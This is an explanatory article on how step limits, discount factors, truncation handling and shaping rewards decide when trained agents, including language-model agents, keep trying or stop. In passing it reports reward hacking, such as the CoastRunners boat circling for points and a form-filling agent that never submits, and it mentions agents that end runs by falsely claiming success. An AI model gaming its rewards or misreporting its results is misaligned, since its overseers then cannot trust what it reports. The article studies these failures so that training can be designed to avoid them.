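# How episode limits, discounting and reward design make trained agents persist or stop

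## What persistence means in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers long used the method mainly on games and simulated robots; developers now also use it on language models that write software, search the web or operate other programs. An agent's persistence is how long it works at a task before stopping on its own. This depends partly on settings its designers chose, often for practical reasons such as the cost of computing.

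People and agents can both keep working on a problem that has no solution. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Alquist, Baumeister and colleagues (2020) left students alone with a highlighter and a stack of copies of a line-tracing puzzle. The students didn't know the puzzle was impossible, and they could ring a bell to stop. The researchers used the minutes before the bell and the number of copies marked as measures of self-control, since continuing meant overriding the impulse to quit.

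Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built something similar for language models that call outside tools, such as a payment service. They ran several models on solvable tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and took those tools away. The agent could then reply with an explicit STOP signal or carry on with the tools that remained. An agent that carries on looks much like the student with the highlighter. But if training rewarded only finished tasks, and never a correct report that a task was impossible, the agent may carry on simply because training reinforced that behaviour.

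### Counting steps before a voluntary stop

One can measure persistence by counting the steps, turns or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an agent uses before it chooses to stop. This requires a stop action, which lets the agent end the task itself. Without one, every unsuccessful run lasts until someone cuts it off, so its length reflects only the cut-off. Even with a stop action, a run that reaches the limit gives only a minimum for the agent's persistence. Three of the students were still tracing when the experimenter interrupted them after 30 minutes, so we know only that they would have lasted at least that long.

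Unsolvable tasks show persistence most clearly, because success on a solvable task may end the run before the agent's willingness to continue is tested. Cheng and colleagues mainly use the false continue rate, which is the share of impossible tasks on which the agent goes ahead. But their instructions ask for a verdict on feasibility before any work starts, so the rate records an initial decision, not how long the agent persists. Their token counts, taken up to the stop or eventual failure, come closer to measuring that. An agent can also end a run quickly by falsely claiming success, which looks like low persistence in a step count but is quite different from admitting defeat.

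### A box and ten keys

A small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. An agent meets locked boxes, each with a ring of ten keys. Exactly one key fits in half of the boxes, and no key fits in the rest. The agent cannot tell by looking which kind of box it has. At each step it can try a key or set the box aside, which is its stop action.

The agent's policy is the learned rule that determines what it does next from what it observes (here, which keys have already failed). "Try every key once, then set the box aside" is one policy, and "set the box aside after three failures" is another. An episode is one run at one box, from the start until the run ends or is cut off. Suppose the agent gets a completion reward, which comes only at the end of an episode and is 1 if the box was opened and 0 otherwise.

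What training tries to increase is the return, the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Delay does not reduce a reward's value when γ = 1, and only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0.

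The value function estimates the return still to come from a given position. With γ = 1 and a policy that tries every key once, the value before the first try is 1/2, the share of boxes that open. After five failures it is 1/3, because every hopeless box reaches five failures but only half of the others do, so two-thirds of the boxes still closed at that point are hopeless. An agent has to learn these values from experience. It can wait until each episode ends and use the actual return, or it can bootstrap, which means using its own estimate for the next position as part of the learning target. When a sixth key fails, bootstrapping moves the estimate for "five failures" towards the estimate for "six failures" (correct value 2/7) without waiting for the episode to end.

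The advantage measures how much better or worse an action turns out than the value function predicted, and it sets how strongly training reinforces that action. Setting the box aside after five failures returns 0 when the policy could expect 1/3, so its advantage is −1/3 and training makes stopping at that point less likely. That is reasonable while untried keys remain. After the tenth failure, the value is zero because setting the box aside and retrying the old keys both return 0, whatever the discount factor. A pure completion reward therefore doesn't favor either action.

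An agent that almost never succeeds has very little to learn from, so designers sometimes add a shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. For example, an agent trying keys in a lock might get a small reward for each key that turns partway. Shaping rewards can speed up learning, but badly chosen ones can change which policy receives the most reward.

### Termination and truncation

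*Handling Time Limits*, part of the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium, a software library of simulated tasks, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination is an ending that belongs to the task, such as success, failure or a robot falling over. Truncation is an ending imposed by an outside condition, usually a limit on the number of steps. If an agent is trying to open a box, the episode terminates when the agent opens the box or sets it aside. If the trainers save computing time by stopping every run after five tries, they truncate the episode.

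Once the agent has opened the box or set it aside, it can earn nothing more, so the value of that final position is zero by definition. If the run is instead halted after five tries, five keys remain untried and the box is still worth 1/3. The halt itself gives no evidence about the box. A learning algorithm can count that remaining 1/3 or treat it as zero, and the choice affects what the agent learns.

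The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that outside limits keep an agent from wandering in circles forever, and that frequent restarts give it more varied experience. The agent's observations do not normally include such a limit, so from the agent's position the halt could come at any moment. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, by Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), separates this case from tasks where the deadline is part of the task itself. If the box's owner comes to collect it after five tries, for example, the agent should be able to see how much time remains. That ending counts as termination even though a clock caused it.

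Plenty of working code ignored this distinction. Older versions of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, returned a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation looked at the four top search results for tutorials on one standard learning algorithm and found that only one handled the difference correctly. The library now returns two separate signals.

### How language models become agents

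For a language model, an episode is a series of exchanges with software. In the setup described in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model receives a task and writes an output, which may be a tool call. The environment returns the result, and the two alternate until the model gives a final response. The model receives one reward at the end and zero for every earlier step.

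*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model to write programs that a checking tool can prove correct. It allows 20 turns per episode and one action per turn, and a malformed action still uses up a turn. The score comes from the checker's record and never from the model's own account, so a false claim of success does not raise the score. Other set-ups limit response length instead of turns. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) cut responses off at 32,768 tokens in one of their training set-ups.

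A common family of training methods, which *TRACE* (2026) describes, has the model make several attempts at the same task and scores each one automatically when it ends. These methods don't use a learned value function. In effect, they use the group's average score instead, and an attempt that beats the average gets a positive advantage. If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant that replaces such tasks in the batch with new ones. Under a completion reward, an impossible task always has this result if the grader works, because every attempt fails. An agent that stops on turn two and one that uses all 20 turns both get zero, so training corrects neither habit.

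The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, reports more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of training. Even a slight bias in how the updates treat certain runs can accumulate over that many attempts.

### Two routes from a setting to behaviour

A setting can act through the objective by changing which behaviour earns the most reward. If the agent loses 0.1 for every key it tries, the best policy changes from trying every key to setting the box aside at once. The chance that the next key works is never better than 1 in 11, even when only one is left, so the penalty for each try exceeds its expected reward. Length penalties for language models work the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes one that starts at a safe length and grows as the answer approaches the maximum.

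A setting can also act through the learning rule, changing how the update treats some runs while leaving the rewards and the best policy the same. The main example is truncation masking, which leaves cut-off runs out of the update. A reasonable argument for masking is that a model that was reasoning correctly when it hit the limit should not be penalised for every correct step it had written. However, *AgentOmnia* (2026) raises the concern that masking may bias tool-using models towards longer responses during training. Its recipe discards only the cut-off runs that pass some basic checks and gives the rest a negative reward.

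Zhou and colleagues work out where a tilt could come from. Write $C$ for the event that a run finishes before the cut-off. The average reward over all runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(C)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \bigl(1 - P(C)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{not } C].$$

If cut-off runs are left out of both the policy's update and the value function's training data, then in the idealised case of an accurate value function the update increases only $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the average among finished runs, and ignores the chance of finishing. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its runs and averages 0.6 on those, while another finishes 30% and averages 0.8, and unfinished runs earn zero. Over all runs the first averages 0.54 and the second 0.24, but the masked update moves the policy towards the second because it doesn't directly penalise running out of room. Zhou and colleagues keep the cut-off runs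 in the value function's training data, so the update again takes the chance of finishing into account.

Masking changes the update rather than the objective, if "objective" means the reward as the designers wrote it. That reward still ranks 0.54 above 0.24, but the update no longer follows the ranking. Zhou and colleagues use the word differently when they call masking a shift in the policy's objective. The distinction matters for repair, because an agent that persists because persistence earns more reward needs a different reward, whereas one that persists because of masking needs a different update. Where two behaviours earn exactly the same reward, as they do after the tenth key, the objective favours neither, and the learning rule or habits from earlier training determine what the agent does.

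### The claim about psychology

This suggests that when persistence comes from training settings, we don't need grit, pride or a sunk-cost feeling to explain it. Grit is staying with a long-term goal through setbacks, and a sunk-cost feeling is the urge to continue because of what one has already put in. On this view, the rewards and the update rule are enough to explain why an agent calls useless tools for 20 turns.

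The weaker claim does not imply the stronger one, that such persistence has no counterpart in human psychology. People and animals learn from rewards too. Murphy points out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning, is a special case of the bootstrapped update with the discount factor set to zero. A reward-based account could also explain some human persistence.

If the weaker claim is right, changing a setting while the task stays the same should change how long the agent goes on, in the direction the theory predicts. Past effort should matter only for what it reveals. Five failed keys lower the value of the box from 1/2 to 1/3 because they are evidence about the box. If an agent with the same evidence and prospects went on longer because it had already made five tries, that would be more like a sunk-cost effect. Language models complicate this because they learn from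 human writing before any of this training starts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 35% of that model's 23.8 trillion tokens of initial training text came from English web pages. A model could have picked up its habit of not giving up from such writing.

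## How discounting, costs and deadlines decide when stopping is optimal

With the ring of ten keys, there is nothing new to try after the tenth failure. But many of the tasks that developers give to agents always leave something else to try. For example, an agent can keep editing a failing program, and the tenth edit might work even though the first nine did not. A slightly different model covers these tasks.

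In a simple model of stopping, a task is solvable with probability $q$. If it is solvable, each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of how many have already failed. Otherwise, every attempt fails. The agent doesn't know which kind of task it has. Success gives a reward of $R$ and ends the episode, each attempt has a cost of $c$, and the stop action gives a reward of $s$. The value of $s$ is zero if only completion is rewarded, positive if the designers reward an honest report of failure, and negative if they penalise giving up.

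Suppose $n$ attempts have failed. Either the task was solvable and every attempt missed, which has probability $q(1-p)^n$, or it was never solvable, which has probability $1-q$. The chance that the task is solvable, given the failures, is therefore

$$q_n = \frac{q(1-p)^n}{q(1-p)^n + 1 - q}.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, this falls from 0.5 to 0.26 after ten failures and to 0.11 after twenty, but it never reaches zero.

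Stopping now returns $s$. Trying once more and then stopping costs $c$ straight away and, one step later, brings $R$ with probability $q_n p$ and $s$ otherwise:

$$-c + \gamma\,\bigl[q_n p R + (1 - q_n p)\,s\bigr].$$

The attempt is worth making if this is more than $s$, which rearranges to

$$\gamma\, q_n\, p\,(R - s) > c + (1-\gamma)\,s.$$

The left side is the expected gain from the attempt, and the right side is its direct cost plus the loss from receiving the stop payment one step later. The number of failures affects the decision only through $q_n$, so the rule produces no sunk-cost effect.

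MIT's *6.231 Dynamic Programming* illustrates the version without discounting or a stop payment with a search for treasure at a site that may be empty. The searcher should dig again exactly when the expected value of the treasure found in the next dig is at least the cost of digging.

### Why looking one step ahead is enough

The rule only needs to compare stopping now with making one more attempt, because each failure lowers $q_n$. If the next attempt isn't worth making, the ones after it will be worth even less, so they can't make up the loss.

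*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of optimal stopping, proves that it is optimal to stop as soon as the one-step comparison favours stopping, provided the problem has a last possible step and the comparison, once it favours stopping, continues to do so. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one attempt left, the one-step comparison covers every remaining option. If it favours stopping there, the value of being at that point is exactly the reward for stopping, so the decision one step earlier reduces to the same comparison, and so on back to the present.

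The key ring lacks this property. Each failed key makes it more likely that no key fits, but it also leaves fewer keys, and the chance that the next one fits rises from 1 in 20 for the first key to 1 in 11 for the last. Suppose each try costs 0.06 and opening the box gives a reward of 1. The first key has an expected reward of only 0.05, so an agent that looks one step ahead would stop. But trying keys until one fits or none remain opens the box half the time and takes 7.75 tries on average, so the expected reward of 0.5 exceeds the expected cost of 0.465 by 0.035.

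*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) gives a case in which looking two steps ahead is not enough. An object is in the first of two boxes with probability 0.4 and in the second with probability 0.6. Each search costs 50, and finding the object pays 100. A search of the first box never misses the object, while a search of the second misses it 35% of the time. No plan with one or two searches makes a profit, but searching the first box once and then the second up to twice gains about 2 on average, because a failed search of the first box shows that the object is in the second. An agent with several quite different approaches to a task may face the same problem, so the one-step rule can make it stop too early.

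### When trying is free

Set both the cost and the stop payment to zero, and the condition for continuing becomes

$$\gamma\, q_n\, p\, R > 0.$$

Quitting is never better than continuing, after any number of failures and at any discount factor above zero. The two are equal only if the agent is certain to fail, as it is after the tenth key.

Discounting lowers the task's value but does not by itself make stopping optimal. With $q = 0.5$, $p = 0.1$ and $R = 1$, an agent that never gives up has an expected return of 0.5 at γ = 1, 0.45 at γ = 0.99 and 0.24 at γ = 0.9. Stopping at the start is worth zero in all three cases, so lowering γ gives such an agent no reason to give up sooner.

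According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning set the discount factor γ to 1, so a single reward at the end counts in full however long the response was. If extra turns also carry no penalty and admitting failure earns no reward, the best policy never chooses to stop before solving the task.

### Charging for attempts and paying for stopping

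A small penalty for each attempt can make stopping optimal. Suppose the penalty is 0.01, with $q = 0.5$, $p = 0.1$, $R = 1$ and γ = 1 as before, and no reward for stopping. The agent should continue while $q_n$, the probability that the task is solvable after $n$ failures, is above 0.1. This probability is 0.108 after 20 failures and 0.099 after 21, so the agent quits after 21. By then it has solved 89% of the solvable tasks, and it gives up on the other 11%.

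The mix of training tasks matters as much as the charge. If 95% of the tasks were solvable, failure would be weaker evidence of impossibility, and the same agent should make 49 attempts before quitting. If every task were solvable, failure would be no evidence of impossibility, and the agent should never quit. An agent trained only on solvable tasks would have had no reason to learn when to stop before it was given impossible ones.

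If attempts are free again but stopping earns a reward of 0.2, the condition for continuing at γ = 0.99 is $0.0792\,q_n > 0.002$, or $q_n$ above about 0.025, and the agent stops after 35 failures. At γ = 0.9 the condition is $0.072\,q_n > 0.02$, or $q_n$ above 0.28, and the agent stops after 10 failures. The agent with γ = 0.9 abandons 35% of the solvable tasks, compared with 2.5% for the agent with γ = 0.99.

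At γ = 1 the right side of the rule is zero, so another attempt is always worth making. If it fails, the agent can still collect the full reward for stopping. If there is a known deadline, the agent works until the last moment and then reports failure. The reward makes the agent report failure at the end, but does not make it stop sooner. This matters for any developer who rewards a model for stopping safely, since γ = 1 is the usual setting.

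Without a deadline, this case has no best policy. Stopping after $n$ failures is worth $0.2 + 0.4\,(1 - 0.9^n)$, which rises towards 0.6 as $n$ grows, but never stopping is worth only 0.5 because the agent never collects the stop payment. Ross makes the general point with a box that is free to search. One more search of that box improves any plan, so the only plan that could be best is to search it forever, and that can be a bad plan. In his numerical example, searching the free box forever earns 1, while searching it many times and then paying to search the other box earns about 9.1.

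The reward for stopping can also be too large. If attempts carry no penalty, an agent with γ = 0.9 should stop without trying once that reward reaches about 0.31. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.83.

### The discount factor as a chance of survival

These results are easier to follow if discounting is treated as a risk that the episode will end. Suppose that rewards keep their full value, but at every step there is a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends with nothing. A reward $t$ steps away then arrives with probability $\gamma^t$, so its expected value equals its discounted value. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, call this per-step risk a hazard and show that exponential discounting matches a constant, known hazard.

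The term $(1-\gamma)s$ in the stopping rule is then the stop payment multiplied by the chance of losing it while making one more attempt. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the example of a burglar who succeeds at each burglary with probability β, gains μ on average from each success, and loses everything if caught. The burglar should retire once the accumulated haul reaches βμ/(1 − β). If μ is 100, this threshold is 900 when β is 0.9 and 9,900 when β is 0.99. A burglar with more to lose should stop sooner, for the same reason that an agent with a larger stop payment should.

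An episode that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average is a common measure of the agent's effective horizon, the distance beyond which rewards have little influence on its choices. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Rewards lose influence gradually with distance, and one at the horizon still keeps a little over a third of its value.

OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. The company described this as lengthening the half-life of a future reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. The effective horizon increased from 500 steps to about 3,300.

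For language models, the effect of discounting depends greatly on whether a step is a turn or a token. A discount of 0.99 per turn leaves 82% of a reward 20 turns away, while the same discount per token leaves about two billionths of a reward 2,000 tokens away.

The hazard may also be uncertain. Surviving for a long time is then evidence that the hazard is low, so the agent should discount later steps less steeply. Fedus and colleagues, following earlier work in biology, show that one natural form of uncertainty gives the hyperbolic formula $1/(1+kt)$ in place of $\gamma^t$. With $k = 0.1$, the first step of delay removes 9% of a reward's value, but the fifty-first removes less than 2% of what remains. Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way.

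### How the effect of discounting changes sign

Whether a low discount factor makes an agent give up sooner depends on what the agent is waiting for. The table gives the number of failures after which the best policy stops, with a penalty of 0.01 per attempt and the other numbers as before.

| Stop payment | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 17 | 4 |
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
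| −0.2 | 23 | 25 | never |

Heavier discounting makes the agent stop sooner if stopping is rewarded, because waiting delays the reward, but makes it persist if stopping is penalised, because waiting delays the penalty. At γ = 0.9, delaying a penalty of 0.2 by one step saves 0.02, which is twice the cost of an attempt, so the agent should carry on even when it is certain that the task is impossible. Designers who combine a penalty for giving up with discounting can cause this unintentionally. Ross notes that in his undiscounted search problem, a penalty for quitting is equivalent to a larger reward for finding the object. That holds in the γ = 1 column, where only the difference between $R$ and $s$ matters, but not in the other two.

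Discounting also makes agents less willing to pursue distant goals. Suppose a task is sure to succeed after 200 steps with no step penalty and gives a reward of 1, while stopping gives 0.2. At γ = 0.999 the task is worth 0.82, so the agent should do it. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.13, so the agent should stop at once. If stopping gave no reward, the agent should do the task even at γ = 0.99.

Discounting gives an agent that expects a reward a reason to hurry. In a standard textbook exercise, a robot in a maze receives +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting. After much training, it shows no improvement in escaping, because its return is 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, as long as it gets out eventually. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an exit 10 steps away is worth almost three times as much as one 20 steps away. A penalty of 1 for every step before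 escape would also reward speed, provided that the robot could not quit. If it could quit without penalty, and the reward for escaping were still only 1, the best policy would be to quit immediately unless the exit was one step away.

Language models respond to discounting in the same way. *GEM* (2025) describes training a small model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with each guess answered "higher" or "lower". Lower discount factors led to fewer turns and moved the model towards binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. *GEM* reports that this incentive doesn't work with GRPO, a widely used group-average training method, and that people who use GRPO have adjusted the maximum number of turns instead.

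*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to the length of a model's reasoning. It discounts only the reward for a correct answer, and counts only reasoning tokens towards the delay. If γ is close enough to 1, length matters only when choosing between equally accurate policies. The paper also argues that in its setting a small penalty per step is equivalent to discounting. They are not equivalent in the stopping model, where some runs end in failure. Under discounting, a failed run returns zero whether it takes two steps or 20, while a penalty of 0.01 per step gives the 20-step failure a return of -0.2. Discounting a completion reward therefore shortens successful runs but gives the agent no reason to end failed runs sooner.

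The effect reverses once more when leaving one source of reward means waiting for another. Suppose one source pays 1 at first and 5% less at each further step, while another pays a steady 1 per step but takes ten steps without reward to reach. Staying for one more step delays everything the new source will pay, so the agent should stay only while the current payment is above $\gamma^{10}$. At γ = 0.99 this threshold is 0.90, and the agent should leave after two steps. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.35, and the agent should stay for 21. Heavier discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after the journey, so the agent stays longer at the fading source. Researchers have also set up this situation for simulated foragers.

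### What a known deadline does

Suppose that the agent can see how many attempts remain. Without discounting or a stop payment, the value $J_k$ of a task with solvability $x$ at attempt $k$ follows from the value at the next attempt:

$$J_k(x) = \max\bigl[\,0,\; -c + xpR + (1 - xp)\,J_{k+1}(x')\,\bigr],$$

where $x'$ is the lower chance of solvability after another failure and the value after the last attempt is zero. MIT shows that the solution has the same threshold at every attempt, however many are left. With the 0.01 charge, an agent allowed 3,000 attempts should quit after 21 failures, and so should an agent allowed 30. An agent allowed only 15 should use them all. In this model, a longer limit gives an agent more time without changing when it ought to stop.

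Deadlines matter more when a task needs many steps in a row. If finishing takes 12 more steps and only 10 remain, further work earns nothing. An agent that is penalized for each step should then stop at once, but one that isn't has no reason to stop unless stopping earns a reward.

A deadline also determines when an undiscounted agent should take a reward for stopping. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem called the Last Moment problem. The agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but every step after the jump gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. The agent can learn this policy if it can see the remaining time; otherwise, the best it can do is never jump.

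To an agent that cannot observe the time, a cut-off resembles the hazard from the survival interpretation. If the chance of a cut-off were a constant 1% per step, an undiscounted agent with free attempts and a stop payment of 0.2 should stop after 35 failures, just as it does at γ = 0.99. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can work out the remaining time by counting its steps if the limit never changes. A language model that can still read its earlier turns could do this too.

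### What the model leaves out

Training may not find the best policy that the stopping rule describes, because expected reward changes little near the best stopping point. With the 0.01 charge, quitting after 21 failures earns 0.296 on average, compared with 0.282 after 15 and 0.281 after 30. An agent could therefore stop six failures early or nine late and lose only about 5% of its expected reward, a difference that random variation between training runs could easily hide.

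When attempts are free, the expected gain from continuing also becomes small. After 50 failures the task is solvable with probability 0.005, so an agent that persists from there would succeed in about one episode in 200. Under group-average training, nearly all groups that get this far will contain only failures, so the update rarely reinforces continuing, even though the objective still favours it.

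The model also gives the agent a belief $q_n$ and the numbers needed to calculate it, but a trained network receives neither. It can behave as though it had such a belief only if training included both solvable and unsolvable tasks and rewarded it for treating them differently. Its attempts aren't independent either. A programmer's fifth attempt often uses what they learned from the first four, which would make $p$ rise with experience. An agent that repeats the same mistake has a $p$ close to zero, even on a task that someone else could solve. Shaping rewards would also change the calculation, because a reward for a failed attempt effectively lowers that attempt's cost.

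## How rewards for progress change the choice between quitting and continuing

An agent rewarded only for completing a task learns nothing from that reward until it has succeeded at least once. If a task takes 20 steps and an untrained agent gets each one right half the time, it succeeds in about one episode in a million. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) simulated a task that took more than 12 million attempts to complete once.

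Shaping rewards give the agent something to learn from in the meantime. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on grid puzzles such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. In one of these puzzles, the success rate was 2.3% with the completion reward alone and 97.6% with shaping rewards that a language model had written and then revised after short trial runs. But bad shaping rewards can also reduce success. In a puzzle about crossing a gap in a field of lava, the language model's unrevised shaping rewards lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%.

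Shaping also affects when an agent should stop. In the stopping model, a reward of 0.01 for each failed attempt cancels the penalty of 0.01, so the agent should never quit, whereas without the reward it should quit after 21 failures.

### Rewards that an agent can collect in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

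Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an agent on a short road. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal gives an extra 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so every round trip adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, the agent can collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

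OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) calls the targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy. However, the points were the game's own score, not a reward added to speed up learning. OpenAI had assumed that a high score meant finishing the race.

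In both cases, finishing or quitting would have stopped the agent from earning more points. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs for this reason. A bonus that the agent can collect only once doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which policy is best.

### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to finishing. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the shaping reward

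$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping rewards the agent for moving forward and takes that reward away if it moves back. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step along the road, so a step back now loses an extra 3. A round trip still loses 2, as it did without shaping.

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

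Every potential between the first and the last is added once on arrival and subtracted once on departure, so these terms cancel. The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so if the final state always has potential zero, shaping changes the return of every run from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward, apart from one that rescales the original, can change the best policy in some tasks.

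The discount factor in $F$ has to match the one in the return. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent moves back and forth between states with potentials 0 and 1. With the correct $F$, it receives 0.9 on the way up and loses 1 on the way back, which is discounted to 0.9, so the round trip adds nothing to the return. If the designer leaves γ out of $F$, the agent receives 1 and then loses a discounted 0.9, so it can keep gaining reward by going back and forth.

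Potential-based shaping gives an agent no added reason to continue, even though the agent loses reward when it quits. An agent that has made 90% of the progress on a task, with a potential of 0.9, loses 0.9 if it stops, but it will lose the same amount overall whenever and however the episode ends, even if it succeeds. Discounting makes a later loss smaller, but waiting doesn't help. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses another 0.009 for each step it spends in the same state, which exactly offsets the benefit of the delay.

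Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several standard algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting the agent with higher value estimates for states with higher potential. The shaping can affect how long a partly trained agent persists, because it changes what the agent tries first, but it doesn't change what the agent should eventually learn.

### What a cut-off leaves behind

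All this depends on the final potential being zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while the second gives no reward and has potential 1,000. With shaping, the second ending has the higher return whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ points out that stopping runs after a fixed number of steps creates many such endings, because any state where a run stops is a final state for that run.

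Suppose a programmer sets the potential to zero when an episode terminates but forgets to do so when it is truncated. An agent that continues to the limit then keeps the potential it would have lost by quitting. Reaching the limit after $T$ steps therefore earns $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ more in shaping rewards than quitting.

An agent stuck at 90% progress on an impossible task has collected 0.9 in shaping rewards, assuming γ = 1, a starting potential of zero and no penalty for extra steps. If it honestly reports failure, it loses the 0.9 and receives a reward of 0.2, for a total return of 0.2. If it does nothing useful until the episode limit, its return is 0.9. The agent should therefore never report failure, whereas without the shaping error it would wait until the last moment and then report it.

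The error can also distort behaviour on solvable tasks. Success earns a reward of 1 and its final potential is zero, so finishing a task that is 90% complete earns only 0.1 more than waiting for the limit. If the last step succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise ended the run in failure, the agent should wait instead of taking it. Raising the reward for honestly reporting failure above 0.9 would make reporting better than waiting, but it would also make reporting failure almost as rewarding as success.

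Discounting weakens the incentive to wait for the cut-off when it is far away. At γ = 0.99, the stuck agent should wait only if the cut-off is at most 149 steps away, and at γ = 0.9 only if it is at most 14 steps away. Otherwise, the agent should report failure at once.

Whether shaping rewards favor quitting or continuing depends on where the designer sets zero on the potential scale. Klassen's slides include a grid world whose potential is minus the estimated number of steps to the goal. If the stuck agent's potential also measured the work remaining, it would be −0.1 instead of 0.9. Quitting would raise it to zero, so quitting would earn 0.1 more than reaching the limit, not counting any reward for an honest report. At γ = 1, the two scales give identical shaping rewards for every step except the last.

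### Two ways to repair it

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a cut-off. The stuck agent then loses its 0.9 at the limit too, so it ends with nothing, compared with 0.2 for an honest report. This works because every run now has the same shaping total. Giving no shaping reward on the last step would not work, because the agent would keep what it had already collected.

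The other solution is to bootstrap from the last state, which treats the cut-off as an interruption instead of an ending. Klassen's slides show that shaping lowers the value of a state by exactly its potential, whatever the policy. A learner that adds the shaped value of the last state to the return therefore adds

$$\gamma^T\bigl[V(s_T)-\Phi(s_T)\bigr],$$

where $V$ is the value without shaping. The second term cancels the potential left over at the cut-off. If the stuck agent would eventually report failure, $V$ is 0.2 and the shaped value is −0.7. Adding this to the 0.9 already collected gives 0.2, the same as reporting failure now.

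| How the run ends | Potential kept at cut-off | Potential set to zero | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest report of failure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cut-off at 90% progress | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |

Bootstrapping needs an accurate value function. If an untrained network estimates the shaped value of the last state as zero instead of −0.7, the cut-off run still appears to earn 0.9. At γ = 1, training may never correct this error, because an agent that always waits for the limit never experiences the loss from quitting, and the network's estimate for the stuck state is then updated only towards itself. Developers who use group-average training can't bootstrap, so they need to set the potential to zero.

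### Progress rewards for language-model agents

Some step-level methods for language models divide the credit for the existing reward more finely instead of rewarding progress. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one called GiGPO, which finds steps where different attempts at a task reached the same situation and compares the returns that followed. *SLEA-RL* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) does this for situations that are similar but not identical. Because these methods add no reward for progress, no potential is left over when an episode is cut off. But if the only reward is for completing the task, they can't teach an agent to give up on an impossible one, because every return they compare is zero.

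Rewarding individual steps can cause the same problem as in the bicycle example. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that an agent rewarded for filling in fields on a web form will fill them in repeatedly without submitting the form. It recommends rewarding steps only when the agent achieves the real goal.

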